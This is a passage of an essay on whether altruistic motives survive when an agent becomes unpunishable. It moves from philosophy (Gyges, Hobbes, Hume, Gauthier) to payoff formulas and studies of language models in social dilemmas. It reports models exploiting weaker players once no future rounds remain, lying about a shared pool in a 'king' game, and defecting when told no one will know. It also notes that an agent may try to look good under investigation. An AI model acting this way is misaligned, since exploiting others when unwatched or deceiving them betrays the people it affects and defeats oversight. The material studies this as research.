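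*Adaptationism, Culture, and the Malleability of Human Nature* (Sripada 2008) argues that evolutionary and cultural explanations of behaviour need not compete, since selection can explain why people learn from their culture at all. Stich applies this to altruism. If a community has norms that require helping, its members will acquire terminal desires to help in the circumstances the norms specify, desires that people in a community without such norms may lack. Selection would then have produced the ability to acquire norms, and local history would explain whom people want to help.

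In *A Framework for the Psychology of Norms*, Sripada and Stich (2012) collect evidence that people want to follow norms for their own sake. They claim only that this desire adds to whatever selfish reasons people have, not that people always act on it. In a study of 15 small-scale societies, much of the difference in adults' fairness norms was already present in nine-year-olds. Some people return lost wallets full of cash or take their litter home from an empty beach. People also cooperate in anonymous one-shot games, which Sripada and Stich consider perhaps their most compelling evidence.

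That evidence is weaker than they suggest, because people may cooperate in one-shot games for the reasons Delton and colleagues gave, without following any norm. Sripada and Stich also cite Batson's experiments, but if Batson is right, the women who took Elaine's place wanted her suffering to end, which is different from wanting to follow a rule.

Kelly and Davis (2017), in *Social Norms and Human Normative Psychology*, compare this evolutionary approach with the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri's account, in which people follow a norm because they expect others to follow it and believe that others think they should. If Bicchieri is right about a particular norm, people should stop following it once they learn that nobody else follows it or expects them to. Someone who had learned to follow the norm for its own sake would still have a reason to follow it alone.

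### When the rule harms the person

Suppose Emma still follows a norm of visiting sick neighbours and bringing them food. One neighbour is having treatment that weakens her immune system, and the doctor has explained that any visitor could give her a fatal infection. If Emma cares about her neighbour, she will stay away and perhaps telephone. If she is attached only to the rule, she will still want to visit, even though she knows this could kill her neighbour.

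Most people would make an exception, and many norms allow for exceptions. A norm might also require people to do whatever is best for a sick neighbour, in which case someone following the norm would do the same thing as someone acting from concern. To tell the two motives apart, we would have to change the rule. Suppose Emma's community decides that nobody need help members of a certain caste, and her neighbour belongs to it. Emma would still have a reason to help if she cared about her neighbour, but not if she had only been following the rule.

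Sripada and Stich note that some societies permit certain kinds of violence against women, children or marginalised castes. The Semai of Malaysia forbid even insults, while the Yanomamö of South America admire displays of fighting spirit. A mechanism for acquiring whatever norms are common locally could therefore make people want to help others in one place and harm them in another.

Motives are rarely as easy to separate in actual cases as in the example of the sick neighbour. Stich mentions people who feel morally obliged to circumcise their daughters. The practice injures the daughters, but parents may believe that it protects a daughter's reputation or chance of marriage. They could then be acting out of concern for her as well as attachment to the rule.

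Stich says that people who act on desires acquired from helping norms are psychological altruists. The example suggests that this depends on what the norm has made them want. If Emma wants her neighbour to be better off, she cannot get what she wants unless her neighbour benefits, and her desire passes May's test for altruism. If she wants only to make the visit, she can get that even if her neighbour comes to harm.

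### What would end each motive

The table compares these motives with the expectation of repayment. It assumes that nothing else gives the agent a reason to help.

| Why the agent helps | If the partner becomes hostile | If the partner becomes useless but stays friendly | If the agent reflects on where the desire came from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expects repayment | Continues while helping still pays | Stops | Continues while helping still pays |
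| Cares about a friend, given the friend's goodwill | Stops | Continues, unless the concern also depends on usefulness | Usually continues |
| Came to care about the partner after helping for gain | May continue | Continues | May stop |
| Is attached to a rule of helping | Continues if the rule covers enemies | Continues if the rule covers the useless | May stop |

The runner already knows that running will not get him into the Olympics, and his desire to run no longer depends on thinking that it will. So reflection cannot end it the way news that the coffee bar was closed ended the desire to go to Main Street. But he may decide that he would rather not spend every morning on something left over from a failed plan, and try to lose the desire. Whether he succeeds depends on how strong the desire is and on what else he wants.

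Emma might go through her norms one at a time. She may find that she cares about sick people, which gives her a reason to visit them that never depended on God. She may find no such reason for a rule about which foods to eat, and stop following it. This kind of reflection is more likely to weaken attachment to a rule than concern for a person, because someone who asks what a rule is for may discover that it serves nothing they value.

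Ruth's case is different because her concern still depends on something she believes about Maya. If she discovers that Maya's early kindness was a trick, she learns that the goodwill she was responding to may never have existed, and her concern may end. But if she learns only that friendship evolved because friends were useful to our ancestors, or comes to see her sense of honour as an evolutionary shortcut, she learns nothing new about Maya.

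## What theory predicts for an agent that can no longer be punished

Ruth's partner could still betray her, and the farmer's neighbours could still talk about him, but an agent may become so strong or so well hidden that nothing its partners do affects it. More than two thousand years before game theorists worked out the conditions for reciprocity, philosophers asked what such an agent would do.

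### The ring, the Foole and the creatures too weak to resist

The best-known version is in Plato's *Republic*, where the character Glaucon gives an account of why people are just. He says people would most like to wrong others and go unpunished, and most fear being wronged and unable to retaliate. Since few can do the first without risking the second, they agree not to wrong one another. Glaucon tells the story of Gyges, a shepherd who finds a ring that makes him invisible. Gyges seduces the queen, kills the king and takes the throne. Glaucon says that a just man and an unjust man would behave the same way if each had such a ring.

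Plato's Glaucon does not believe this and wants Socrates to refute it. His story still describes a good way to test a motive, which is to take away the consequences and see what the person does. He also proposes the opposite test, in which everyone takes a just man for the worst of men until he dies. If that man stays just, he cannot be doing it for honours or rewards.

The ring makes Gyges invisible but not strong. He still needs other people to grow his food, and until he is king, anyone who caught him could have him executed. Being hard to detect, being hard to hurt and not needing anyone are separate advantages.

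The "Foole" in Hobbes's *Leviathan* (1651) holds that breaking an agreement is reasonable whenever it pays, particularly if the gain is large enough to let a man ignore "the power of other men". Hobbes replies in the chapter *Of Other Laws of Nature* that nobody can defend himself without allies. A man who thinks it reasonable to cheat his allies can join them, or stay with them, only if they misjudge him, and he can't count on that. A rebel may succeed in seizing a kingdom, but he could not reasonably have expected to, and others learn from his success to try the same.

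This reply relies on Hobbes's claim, two chapters earlier, that even the weakest person can kill the strongest, by a secret plot or by joining with others in the same danger. An agent that no plot or alliance could harm would have no such reason to keep its agreements. Hobbes also held that a man who refrains from wrongdoing only out of fear may be guiltless but is not just, because he is guided by what he expects to gain.

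A century later, David Hume, in *Of Justice* (1751), imagined living among rational creatures so weak that they could never resist us or make us feel their resentment. He thought the laws of humanity would bind us to treat them gently, but we would owe them no justice and they could own no property. They would have to give us whatever we wanted, and only our compassion would restrain us. He thought justice exists because it is useful to people who are roughly equal. It would also be useless if everyone cared about others as much as themselves, because nobody needs a promise from someone already eager to help.

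Hume's distinction between humanity and justice is close to the one between terminal concern and conditional cooperation. He did not assume that humanity would be enough. He wrote that Europeans had been tempted to imagine themselves as far above the peoples of the Americas as people are above animals, and had thrown off the restraints of justice and "even of humanity" in their treatment of them.

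### Gauthier's answer and who it leaves out

The philosopher David Gauthier tried to give the Foole a better answer in *Morals by Agreement* (1986). According to MacIntosh's outline of the argument in *Two Gauthiers?*, it is rational to acquire a disposition to act morally towards people who share it, because it brings more utility than any other disposition a person could practically have. Once someone has the disposition, it is rational to act on it. Gauthier used the term "constrained maximisers" for people with this disposition and "straightforward maximisers" for people who always do whatever brings them the most utility.

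Like the conscience in Frank's argument, this disposition pays only if others can see it, at least partly. Gauthier called people who can be read in this way translucent. Suppose half the population is of each kind and everyone plays the one-shot donation game with the usual cost of 1 and benefit of 3. Two constrained maximisers recognise each other with probability *x* and then earn 2 each. A constrained maximiser mistakes a straightforward one for its own kind with probability *y*, and so loses 1 while the other gains 3. On average,

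constrained maximisers earn *x* − *y*/2, and straightforward maximisers earn 3*y*/2.

Constrained maximisers do better if *x* is more than twice *y*. If only one person in ten is a constrained maximiser, *x* has to be more than six times *y*, because chances to cooperate are rarer and chances to be exploited are more common.

*Translucent Players* (2016) describes players who each think others may see what they intend. Suppose a player expects the partner to help, but to refuse if the partner sees that the player intends to cheat. As in the models of reputation, the player then gains nothing by cheating if the chance that the partner sees this intention is at least 1/3.

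In *Constrained maximization reconsidered*, Franssen (1994) works out further limits on how translucent people must be, and objects that Gauthier's argument may hold only for one rational person who joins a population of simple rule-followers. The economist Robert Sugden is more sympathetic. In *On David Gauthier's Theories of Coordination and Cooperation*, he interprets constrained maximisation as a form of team reasoning, in which people ask "What should we do?" instead of "What should I do, given what you will probably do?"

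Even if the argument works among equals, it gives a strong agent no reason to consider a weak one's interests. A woman who owns the only well for miles has a reason to keep her agreements with the neighbour who repairs the pump, but no reason to make one with a traveller who cannot pay, will never come back and could not take the water by force. The traveller may see exactly what she is like, but has nothing to withhold from her. Gauthier accepted that animals, the unborn and people with severe congenital disabilities fall outside a morality based on mutual benefit.

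The traveller may still get water if the neighbour cares about travellers and refuses to work for someone who lets them go thirsty. The owner then has a reason to be generous, but only as long as she needs a working pump. Gauthier also expected people in fair and profitable arrangements to become fond of one another. If so, the owner might come to care about the neighbour for the neighbour's own sake, as in Stich's examples of means that become ends, but this would not help the traveller.

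### When helping stops paying

A single formula can separate the ways in which an agent escapes the influence of others. In each round, the agent gives up *c* to help and receives help worth *b* in return. There is another round with probability *d*, the chance of meeting again that earlier formulas called *w*. If the agent refuses once, it saves *c*. With probability *p* the others find out. They then impose a sanction that costs the agent *s*, and they stop helping it for good. From then on, the agent gets *v* per round by other means, where it would have had *b* − *c*, so it loses *b* − *c* − *v* in every later round. The expected number of later rounds is *d* + *d*² + *d*³ + …, which equals *d*/(1 − *d*). A self-interested agent therefore keeps helping as long as

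*c* ≤ *p*[*s* + *d*(*b* − *c* − *v*)/(1 − *d*)].

The left side is what the agent saves by refusing, and the right side is what it can expect to lose. If detection is certain, there is no sanction, and the agent gets nothing elsewhere, the inequality reduces to the familiar condition that the chance of another round must be at least *c*/*b*.

If *b* = 3, *c* = 1 and *d* = 0.9, detection is certain, and *s* and *v* are both zero, the right side is 0.9 × 2/0.1 = 18. The agent would therefore lose eighteen times what it saved by refusing. The table shows what happens when the agent gains one kind of power and everything else stays the same.

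| What changes | Expected loss from refusing | Does a self-interested agent help? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 18 | Yes |
| The chance of detection falls to 5% | 0.9 | No |
| The others' help is worth only 1.05 | 0.45 | No |
| The agent can get 2 per round without them | 0 | No |
| It can get 2 per round without them, but refusing brings a certain sanction of 2 | 2 | Yes |

The second row describes Gyges with his ring, and the third and fourth describe the farmer with the combine harvester. The last row shows that punishment matters so much once an agent is independent because others can no longer influence it by withholding help, only through their ability to hurt it.

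Several small gains in power can have the same effect as one large one. Refusing would still lose the agent 5.4 if the only change were a fall in the chance of detection to 30%, 9 if it were a fall in the value of the others' help to 2, and 11.7 if it were that the agent could get 0.7 per round elsewhere. But if all three changes happened together, refusing would lose it only 0.3 × 0.9 × 0.3/0.1 = 0.81, and it would stop helping. Checking each change separately would miss this, because each one alone leaves a wide margin.

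The formula also shows how strong Hobbes's reply is. An agent that wrongly thinks it is beyond punishment loses as much as one that mistakes a long relationship for a one-shot meeting, so it should refuse to help only if it is more than about 94% sure that it can't be punished. A selfish agent that has recently become powerful may therefore keep helping for some time while it finds out how secure it is, and its help during that time is poor evidence of concern for others.

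Helping can also require less sacrifice as an agent grows richer. If *c* fell to 0.01, even a 5% chance of detection would be enough to keep the agent helping. But once it can do at least as well alone and nobody can punish it, the right side is zero or less, and a purely self-interested agent will not give up even 0.01 units to help.

### What terminal concern changes

For an agent that cares about the other, the condition is the same as in the last round of a donation game. With a weight of *a* on the other's benefit *B*, it helps whenever

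*aB* ≥ *c*.

This condition does not depend on detection, sanctions, later rounds or what the other party can offer. With *B* = 3 and *c* = 1, an agent with a weight of 1/2 values helping at 1.5, which exceeds the cost of 1, so it helps in every row of the table.

Weak concern gives less protection. An agent that gives the other's welfare a weight of 0.2 values the same help at 0.6, which is too little to make it help for that reason alone. It helps while the other can respond, because it would also lose 18 by refusing. Once the other can no longer respond, it stops helping, even though its concern is terminal and has not changed.

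Greater power can also raise *c*, since the cost of helping includes whatever else the agent could have done with its resources. Suppose a landowner lets a poor family use a field. The family gains 3, and she gives up the 1 she could earn from it herself. If she gives the family's gain a weight of 1/2, it counts as 1.5 to her, so she lets them stay. If she then gains connections that let her sell the use of the field for 30, the same concern is no longer enough. So this condition is independent of the agent's power only if power doesn't change the cost of helping.

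A powerful agent also has to decide whether to take from others, which is the situation Hume described. If the agent would gain *g* by taking something and the other would lose *h*, the agent holds back only if *ah* ≥ *g*. When the loss equals the gain, an agent with any weight below 1 will take. The landowner with a weight of 1/2 would give up 1 to bring the family 3, but she would also take something worth 1 to her if the family lost only 1. Concern strong enough to produce considerable generosity can therefore be too weak to prevent exploitation. This danger may be smaller because a poor family usually suffers more from losing a loaf than a rich landowner gains from having it, and because she may also be attached to a rule against stealing.

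### Reciprocity among unequals

Most models of repeated games make the players identical, so they cannot show how unequal players can be before reciprocity fails. In *Social dilemmas among unequals*, Hauser, Hilbe and colleagues (2019) studied groups in which some players receive more income than others in every round. Each player decides how much of it to put into a common project. The project multiplies each contribution by the contributor's productivity, and the players share the total equally.

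Suppose two players receive 100 units between them in every round and both have a productivity of 1.6. Each unit a player contributes brings 0.8 to each of them, so the contributor loses 0.2 and the other player gains 0.8. Hauser and colleagues' condition for everyone to contribute everything has the same form as before, *c* ≤ *db*. The table applies it to the richer player when the chance of another round is 0.9.

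| Richer player's income | Loses by contributing it all (*c*) | Gains from the other's contribution (*b*) | 0.9 × *b* | Can full cooperation last? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 10 | 40 | 36 | Yes |
| 75 | 15 | 20 | 18 | Yes |
| 80 | 16 | 16 | 14.4 | No |

In the last case, the poorer player would benefit from continuing, losing 4 and gaining 64 per round, but has too little to withhold to deter the richer player from defecting. Hauser and colleagues prove that in every game of this general kind, full cooperation cannot last if one player's share of the income exceeds some threshold, however likely another round is. When they simulated players who gradually adopted more profitable strategies, cooperation also failed to evolve if one player received almost all the income.

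Partial cooperation can survive more inequality. If the richer player receives 90 units, the other player's contribution of 10 is worth 8 to them, and they would give up at most 0.9 × 8 = 7.2 to keep receiving it. They lose 0.2 on each unit they contribute, so they would contribute up to 36 of their 90. This amount shrinks towards zero as the other player's income does.

When one player is more productive, full cooperation is easiest to sustain if that player also has the higher income. With productivities of 1.9 and 1.3, Hauser and colleagues' formula gives the more productive player about 69% of total income. That player gets back 0.95 of every unit contributed and so loses little by contributing, while the less productive player has less to gain by holding back.

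They tested this with 436 people recruited online, who played in pairs for at least 20 rounds. Pairs in which the more productive player had the higher income contributed much more than pairs in which the less productive player had it, and they earned the largest surplus of any group. When the richer player was the more productive one, most contributed the same fraction of their income as their partners did, even though this meant giving three times as much. When the richer player was the less productive one, they often matched only the amount their partners gave. This is roughly what we would expect from self-interest, because if the less productive player has three quarters of the income, full cooperation costs that player about 26 per round and brings in about 24.

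These richer players were stronger than their partners but still stood to lose if the partners stopped contributing. The experiment supports the claim that reciprocity works while each side has some influence over the other. It did not test what people do when one side has no influence over the other.

### A powerful player whose strategy others can read

In the dictator game, the recipient can do nothing in reply. Glass (2026), in *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game*, asks whether a selfish dictator might still share if every player could read every other player's strategy. He imagines two civilisations meeting in space, one far more advanced. The advanced one can do what it likes, but it may some day meet a civilisation that is stronger still and can tell how it treats weaker ones.

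Each strategy in the game is a short text. The simplest two are always to share and always to take. "Mirror" shares with exactly those players who would share with it. A dictator with 60 units either splits them equally or keeps them all. A language model reads both players' texts to determine which of these the dictator's strategy requires. A player values *x* units at ln(1 + *x*), so each extra unit is worth less than the one before. Sharing lowers the dictator's value from 4.11 to 3.43, a loss of 0.68, and raises the recipient's from 0 to 3.43, a gain about five times as large.

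Glass entered nine strategies in a tournament where each played every strategy, including itself, in both roles. Mirror came first with 59.1 points. The always-share strategy came eighth with 48.1. The always-take strategy came last with 40.4, because every other strategy except always-share read its text and took from it. Two other language models matched more than 96% of the first model's decisions.

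So a selfish player can do best by adopting a strategy that shares with weaker players. But this depends on several assumptions, most importantly that everyone takes both roles. Suppose a player is the dictator with probability *k* and meets only Mirrors. It gets 3.43 in either role if it shares. If it takes, it gets 4.11 as dictator and nothing as recipient, an average of 4.11*k*. Sharing is better only if *k* is below about 0.835, so the player must expect to be the recipient at least about one time in six. A player who is certain never to be the weaker side does better by taking, no matter how clearly others can read its strategy.

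The result also depends on the shape of the utility function. If thirty units were worth half as much as sixty, players who took each role equally often would earn the same whether everybody shared or everybody took. Sharing raises the total only because the units are worth more to someone who has none. Economists call players who value units this way risk-averse, because they prefer a certain thirty units to an even chance of sixty or nothing. Players who preferred the gamble would end up taking. Glass says that all his cooperative results require the stronger side to have diminishing returns of this kind, and that we do not know whether an advanced AI system would have them.

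Players in the game also cannot lie about their strategies. A player that could publish Mirror's text and then take would escape punishment, like the wearer of the ring of Gyges. Glass acknowledges this and points out that outside the game, we would have to investigate an agent that may be trying to look good under investigation. When two Mirrors meet, sharing by both and taking by both are equally consistent outcomes. The language model that refereed the game chose sharing because that seemed to be what the strategies' author intended, so some of the cooperation came from the model's choice.

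Again, a dictator with terminal concern for the recipient can share without expecting a change of roles. A dictator who gives the recipient's payoff a weight of at least 0.68/3.43, or about 0.2, will share even with someone who would never share in return. If thirty units were worth half as much as sixty, the weight would have to be at least 1, because the recipient would gain only as much as the dictator lost.

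Glass also considers authors who choose a strategy partly or wholly to increase everyone's total welfare. They mostly choose the same conditional strategies as selfish authors, since these discourage others from taking. A group of authors devoted to total welfare does worse by always sharing than by adopting any other strategy except always taking. Even a complete and honest description of how an agent behaves towards possible equals may therefore reveal very little about whether it cares about them. But a selfish author that learned it would always be the dictator would want to rewrite its strategy, while one that cared enough about the recipient would have no reason to.

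### Lasting in an agent and lasting in its descendants

If a powerful agent cares about the weak for their own sake, its power gives it no reason to stop. But that concern may still disappear over later generations. Suppose half of a population of powerful agents spend resources on helpless outsiders and so leave 1% fewer offspring than the rest. Even if no agent ever changes its motive and offspring inherit their parent's, only about 27% of the population will have the concern after a hundred generations, and fewer than 1% after five hundred.

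In *Empathy Modeling in Active Inference Agents for Perspective-Taking and Alignment*, Albarracin, Pae and colleagues (2026) built agents that, like those in Salahshour and Couzin's model, give a fixed share of weight to their partner's payoff. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, two agents kept cooperating when both gave it a large enough share. Agents that gave it no weight did not start cooperating when they became better at predicting their partners. When one agent gave its partner's payoff much more weight than the other did, the other exploited it.

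In the game, two cooperators get 3 each, two defectors get 1 each, and a defector paired with a cooperator gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. An agent that weights both payoffs equally values cooperating with a defector at 2.5 and defecting against one at 1, so it keeps cooperating and earns 0 per round while its partner earns 5. The agent's motive is stable, but if payoffs were offspring, such agents would soon disappear from a population of defectors.

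Whether unconditional generosity survives selection also depends on which other strategies are present. Glass modelled selection among his nine strategies from 2,000 random starting mixtures. In about 80% of cases, the strategy that always shares died out. These mixtures tended to contain many players who punish anyone that shares with exploiters. In the other 20%, unconditional sharers survived because enough players followed a strategy called "Chivalry", which treats others as they would treat an unconditional sharer. Agents that exploited the generous then lost more from Chivalry's response than they gained. This protection requires players strong enough to impose that loss, so it would not work against an agent that nobody can hurt.

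Selection need not act on a powerful agent. It requires agents that differ in their motives, pass them on and leave different numbers of descendants. A single agent that lives indefinitely, or makes exact copies of itself and has no rivals, does not meet these conditions, and its original motives could last as long as it does. If there are rivals, selection acts most strongly against concern that leads to large sacrifices. An agent that values another's gain one hundredth as much as its own helps only when the other gains at least a hundred times what the agent gives up. It will do little for the weak, but it will give up so little that its concern may last for a very long time.

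Power may also be too rare or too brief for selection to shape motives for it. Suppose that one generation in twenty is beyond punishment and the others live among equals, where individuals that help leave more descendants. The most successful trait would be to help except when powerful, but an individual with that trait has to recognise when it is safe to stop helping. Stopping at the wrong time does it far more harm than stopping at the right time does it good. Unless its judgement is very good, it will therefore leave fewer descendants than an individual that cares about its companions regardless of its power. An individual of this second kind may one day hold power over its companions without having evolved any way to stop caring about them.

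## Experiments in which one player holds the power or the last move

Cleaner wrasse are small coral reef fish that eat parasites off the skin of other fish, called clients, which hold still for them. The clients a cleaner meets each day differ greatly in strength. Cleaners prefer to cheat by eating the client's protective mucus instead of the parasites. Clients often jolt when this happens, so researchers can count the jolts to estimate how often cleaners cheat.

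In 2002 the biologists Redouan Bshary and Alexandra Grutter compared clients that differed in how they could respond to cheating. Predatory clients, which could eat the cleaner, jolted less often than harmless ones. Harmless clients with several cleaners in reach tended to leave a cleaner that cheated and visit another, while those with only one in reach chased the cheat.

Predators may differ from other clients in ways unrelated to retaliation, such as how their mucus tastes. In an experiment published in 2005, Bshary and Grutter therefore replaced the clients with plates of food. The cleaners preferred prawn to fish flakes, but whenever a cleaner ate prawn, the experimenters used a lever to make the plate chase it or move away. After six learning trials, the cleaners ate more of the flakes. A plate has no welfare, so the cleaners cannot have changed their behaviour out of concern for it,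 and the prospect of a chase or an early end to the meal was enough to change it.

### Bosses and kings

*Bosses and Kings* (Cox, Ostrom and Walker, 2011) studied people with power over others in a game with a shared pool of money. Four strangers start with $120 in the pool, and each can take up to $30 in steps of $3. A player earns $1 for every $3 they take, and the four share whatever is left equally. Taking $3 also lowers each player's share by $0.75, so the taker gains $0.25 overall and the other three lose a total of $2.25. Each player earns $30 if nobody takes anything and $10 if everybody takes the maximum.

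In some groups, all four players chose at the same time. In others, three "workers" chose first and a "boss" chose last, after seeing what they had taken, but the boss could still take no more than $30. In a third set of groups, a "king" chose last, after three "peasants", and could take everything that remained.

Each group played once and anonymously, so the peasants could not retaliate against a king who took the rest of the pool. A selfish king should take all of it. A king who found the full $120 would gain $10 by taking it, and the peasants would lose $90. The rule for the last round of a donation game implies that a king should leave the money alone if he values the peasants' earnings at least a ninth as much as his own.

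*Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (Borah, 2026) reports that 19 kings took an average of $18.16. It also reports that the peasants left $13.41, which makes sense only as an amount per peasant, since three people who can take at most $30 each must leave at least $30 in total. On that reading, a king typically found about $70 in the pool and took a quarter of it. If the $18.16 is instead the king's own earnings, at $1 for every $3 taken, kings took more than three quarters of the pool. Either way, kings left some money on average, which purely selfish kings would not have done. But the average could come from many kings who each held back a little, or from a few who took nothing and others who took everything.

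Cox and colleagues also ran a version with the same payoffs in which the players began with their own money and chose how much to contribute to a group fund. Another 19 kings took an average of only $0.63 in this version. Unless these kings had much less available to take, a fixed concern for other people's earnings doesn't easily explain the difference, because the peasants lose the same amount in both versions. The kings may have felt grateful to people who had contributed their own money, or they may have followed a rule against taking what someone else has put in. Either motive could protect contributors from a powerful player but give much less protection to people who only depend on a common resource.

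### Language models as kings

Borah adapted the shared-pool game for language models. Four copies of the same model play for up to twelve rounds. After each round, whatever is left in the pool doubles, up to $120, but the pool collapses if less than $12 is left. Starting from a full pool, the group can take $60 every round without shrinking it. The instructions give the rules, the payoffs and the number of rounds remaining, but they do not tell the agents to be generous or selfish.

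Borah ran each condition five times. In one extra condition, the king announced the size of the pool before the peasants chose and could lie about it. The table shows how many of the five runs lasted all twelve rounds.

| Model | Equal players | Boss | King | King who can lie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 5 | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| GPT-5 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4o mini | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 5 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
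| o3 | 5 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| o4-mini | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 5 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Grok 4.1 | 5 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |

Averaged over the first six models, the survival rate fell by 53% with a boss and by 77% with a king. The results do not seem to depend on the word "king", since GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini behaved much the same when Borah called the players Agent A and Agent D. But five runs are less evidence than they seem, because Borah used the least random setting and some models produced the same result every time. With more randomness, GPT-4o's pool survived in four of five runs with a king.

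A collapse is poor evidence that a king was selfish, because it hurts the king too. GPT-4o mini's kings took an average of $72.60 in the first round, which earned them about $24 and destroyed the pool. When GPT-4o played, the pool lasted and agents earned an average of $238 each. A selfish king who thought ahead would have preserved the pool, so the early collapses are at least as much evidence of poor planning as of a lack of concern for the peasants.

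The pool's survival is not good evidence of concern either. As a boss, GPT-5 took about $30, the most it was allowed, in every round. The pool lasted because the three workers took only about $9 each. When GPT-5 was king, with no limit, the pool lasted fewer than four rounds on average. The limit had protected the workers without changing the boss's aim.

Kings who could lie misstated the size of the pool in 108 of 115 rounds. The instructions had told them that the announcement need not be true. Most gave a figure that was too low, which encourages the peasants to take less. Compared with kings who could not lie, they took a larger share of what the peasants left, but the pool did not collapse significantly sooner.

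### The king's last round

Until the final round, a king has a selfish reason to preserve the pool. Kings played by GPT-4o held back for most of the game, and Borah examined what they did once that reason was gone.

In round 11 of one game, the peasants had taken $12 each and left $84. The king took about $15, explaining that restraint would let the pool recover for the final month. It could have taken $24 and still left enough for a full recovery, so it may have been slightly generous or may not have worked out the exact amount. In round 12 it took about $75. It had written that there was "no need to consider sustainability or regeneration" and that its goal was to maximise its own payoff, although nobody had given it that goal.

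The king earned an extra $5 by taking $75 instead of $15, and the peasants lost a total of $45. A king that gave their earnings even an eighth of the weight of its own would have left the extra money in the pool. In all of GPT-4o's games with a king that reached round 12, both the king and the peasants said they changed strategy because there were no future rounds. Their written reasoning and behaviour changed together, although what a model writes before it acts may not cause the action.

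GPT-4o was the most cooperative of the first six models. Two people classified samples of its reasoning when it played king and judged 90% of them to be concerned with the group. But before the last round, preserving the pool benefits both the group and the king, so reasoning about sustainability could reflect concern for the group or self-interest.

Borah also compares the models with human kings, who played only once and took an average of $18.16. GPT-4o's last round is a fairer comparison than its first, because its kings then had no later rounds to consider either. In the last round they took about four times as much as the human kings. In the first round, with eleven more to play, they took an average of $17.40. The human and model amounts may not be in the same units.

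### The last of ten rounds

In the king game, the last round comes with great power over the other players. Ordinary repeated games between equal players also have a last round, after which nobody can respond, and researchers have tested many more models in these games. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026), 25 models played 38 games, including ten-round versions of the prisoner's dilemma and of games about shared resources. The instructions stated the number of rounds, and the models could see all earlier play. The table shows how often some of the models cooperated.

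| Model | Round 1 | Round 9 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 56% | 57% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 59% | 59% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 61% | 32% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 87% | 54% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 90% | 47% | 2% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2% | 1% | 1% |

People typically cooperate 10% to 20% of the time in the final round of such games. Affonso compares Gemini 3 Pro to the selfish players in the model of Kreps and colleagues, who act like reciprocators until near the end. Affonso thinks cooperation may be a terminal value for Claude Opus 4.6, but also accepts that the model may not be inclined to apply backward induction when deciding whether to cooperate.

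In round ten, however, a selfish player only has to notice that no round follows, which takes no backward induction. Claude Opus 4.6 could probably notice this, since the instructions state the round number and all 25 models did reasonably well in games that require several steps of strategic reasoning. But it might still keep cooperating because it did so in earlier rounds, without considering that this one is the last.

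Claude Opus 4.6's responses to its partners also count against an unconditional value. It cooperated 93% of the time after its partner cooperated, but only 4.5% of the time after its partner defected. The partners were fixed programs, including ones that always cooperated, always defected or played tit-for-tat. If about 59% of them had cooperated in round nine, those two rates alone would produce a 57% cooperation rate for Claude in round ten.

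So the 57% doesn't necessarily mean that Claude exploited 43% of its cooperative partners. It may have cooperated with nearly all of them and refused to cooperate with nearly all the others, as it had in earlier rounds. The comparison with people is also less informative, because the people in those studies played against one another, and their partners were often about to defect too.

Claude was more willing to cooperate with cooperators than with defectors, a pattern that a fixed concern for every partner would not produce. In Affonso's standard prisoner's dilemma, two cooperators get 3 each, two defectors get 1 each, and a lone defector gets 5 while the cooperator gets nothing. Cooperating with a cooperator therefore means giving up 2 so that the partner gains 3, while cooperating with a defector means giving up only 1 so that the partner gains 4. An agent that gave every partner the same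 weight would be more willing to cooperate with defectors.

Claude's behaviour fits a concern that depends on how the partner has behaved, like Ruth's for Maya. It fits equally well with a rule or habit of returning cooperation. Cooperation in the last round counts against pure calculation, but it does not show which of these other motives produced it.

As in the example of Emma's sick neighbour, an experimenter could test for habit by making the usual cooperative move harm the partner in the last round and offering another move that helps the partner and leaves the agent with the same payoff. To distinguish concern from a rule of repaying good treatment, the experimenter could introduce someone who has never been able to help the agent and never will be.

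### When the instructions are selfish

In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) told six models to maximise their own points in four social dilemmas. In one-shot games, all except GPT-4o defected almost every time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was among those that defected, though it had always cooperated in the first round of Affonso's repeated games.

The two experiments differ both in whether the game was repeated and in the models' assigned goal, so we cannot say which difference mattered more. If the instruction mattered, the model's behavior under it may not show how the model would act for itself. A kind person buying a house for a client may bargain hard because the client has asked for the lowest price. But anyone who relied on the model's cooperation would still have reason to worry, since a user could end it with a one-sentence instruction.

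Tewolde and colleagues then gave the models several selfish reasons to cooperate. In the repeated games, a pair played another round with probability 0.8. In the reputation games, players changed partners after each round and could see how a new partner had behaved recently. In one version they could also see how that partner's earlier partners had behaved. In other games, players could hand their decision to a mediator whose plan everyone knew, or agree to a contract under which they paid each other for certain actions.

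The table shows how much of the possible gain from cooperation the models achieved on average, where 0% means everyone defected and 100% means everyone cooperated. The last column shows the result after simulated selection, in which models with higher scores became more common.

| Conditions | All six models equally common | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| One-shot game | 7% | 2% |
| Reputation, with partners' histories too | 23% | Not tested |
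| Reputation | 32% | Not tested |
| Repetition | 59% | 99% |
| Mediator | 70% | 100% |
| Contract | 80% | 100% |

In this prisoner's dilemma, a player who cooperated gave up 1 and the partner gained 2, so the 0.8 chance of another round was well above the 1/2 that direct reciprocity requires. In theory, reputation could also have sustained full cooperation, but the models did worse when they had more of the information the theory uses. They often wrote that they were unsure what the other player intended.

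Most of the models' reasoning referred at least partly to their own payoff, even when they cooperated. They had been instructed to pursue their own payoff, and this motive was enough to produce nearly full cooperation in repeated games after selection. In one-shot games, selection removed the more generous models, such as GPT-4o.

### When nobody will know

In *SODE*, Jung, Oh and colleagues (2026) had language models play one-shot games. One sentence in the instructions told the models either that their choice would go on record for future partners to see or that it was anonymous. The study tested five small models whose trained parameters anyone can download. Three were reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and two were ordinary instruction-following models.

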